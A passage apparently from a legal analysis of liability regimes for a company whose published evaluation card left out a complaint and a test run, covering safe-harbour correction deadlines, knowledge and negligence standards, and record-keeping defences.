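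| Strict liability with a safe harbour | Yes, unless corrected promptly | Yes, unless corrected promptly | Yes, unless corrected promptly | Yes, unless corrected promptly |
| Graded scheme | Correction, and probably a penalty | Correction and a penalty, plus investors' losses if reckless | Correction, with a penalty if nobody checked its effect on scores | Correction, with a penalty if the company mishandled it |

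The objection depends most on the assumption about materiality, because under every position, the company is liable for leaving out a complaint only if the omission misled someone.

The positions differ most on the unopened annex. Leaving it closed helps the signatories under a knowledge rule, unless the claimant can prove that they suspected what was in it, but it does not help them under negligence.

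Under the safe harbour, the case would depend on when the company learned of the omission and when it published a correction. Suppose the law allows ten working days for a correction, and a tester notices on the second day after publication that the card omits the fifth run. The company avoids liability if it publishes a prominent correction within the next ten working days, but not if the tester's manager first spends a month discussing whether the run matters.

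A duty to keep records would help honest signatories as much as the state. Suppose the company's file contains a note, dated before publication, in which a biologist explains that a scoring error produced the high result and that rescoring brought it below the threshold. The company would have a good defence to negligence even if the biologist later proved wrong.
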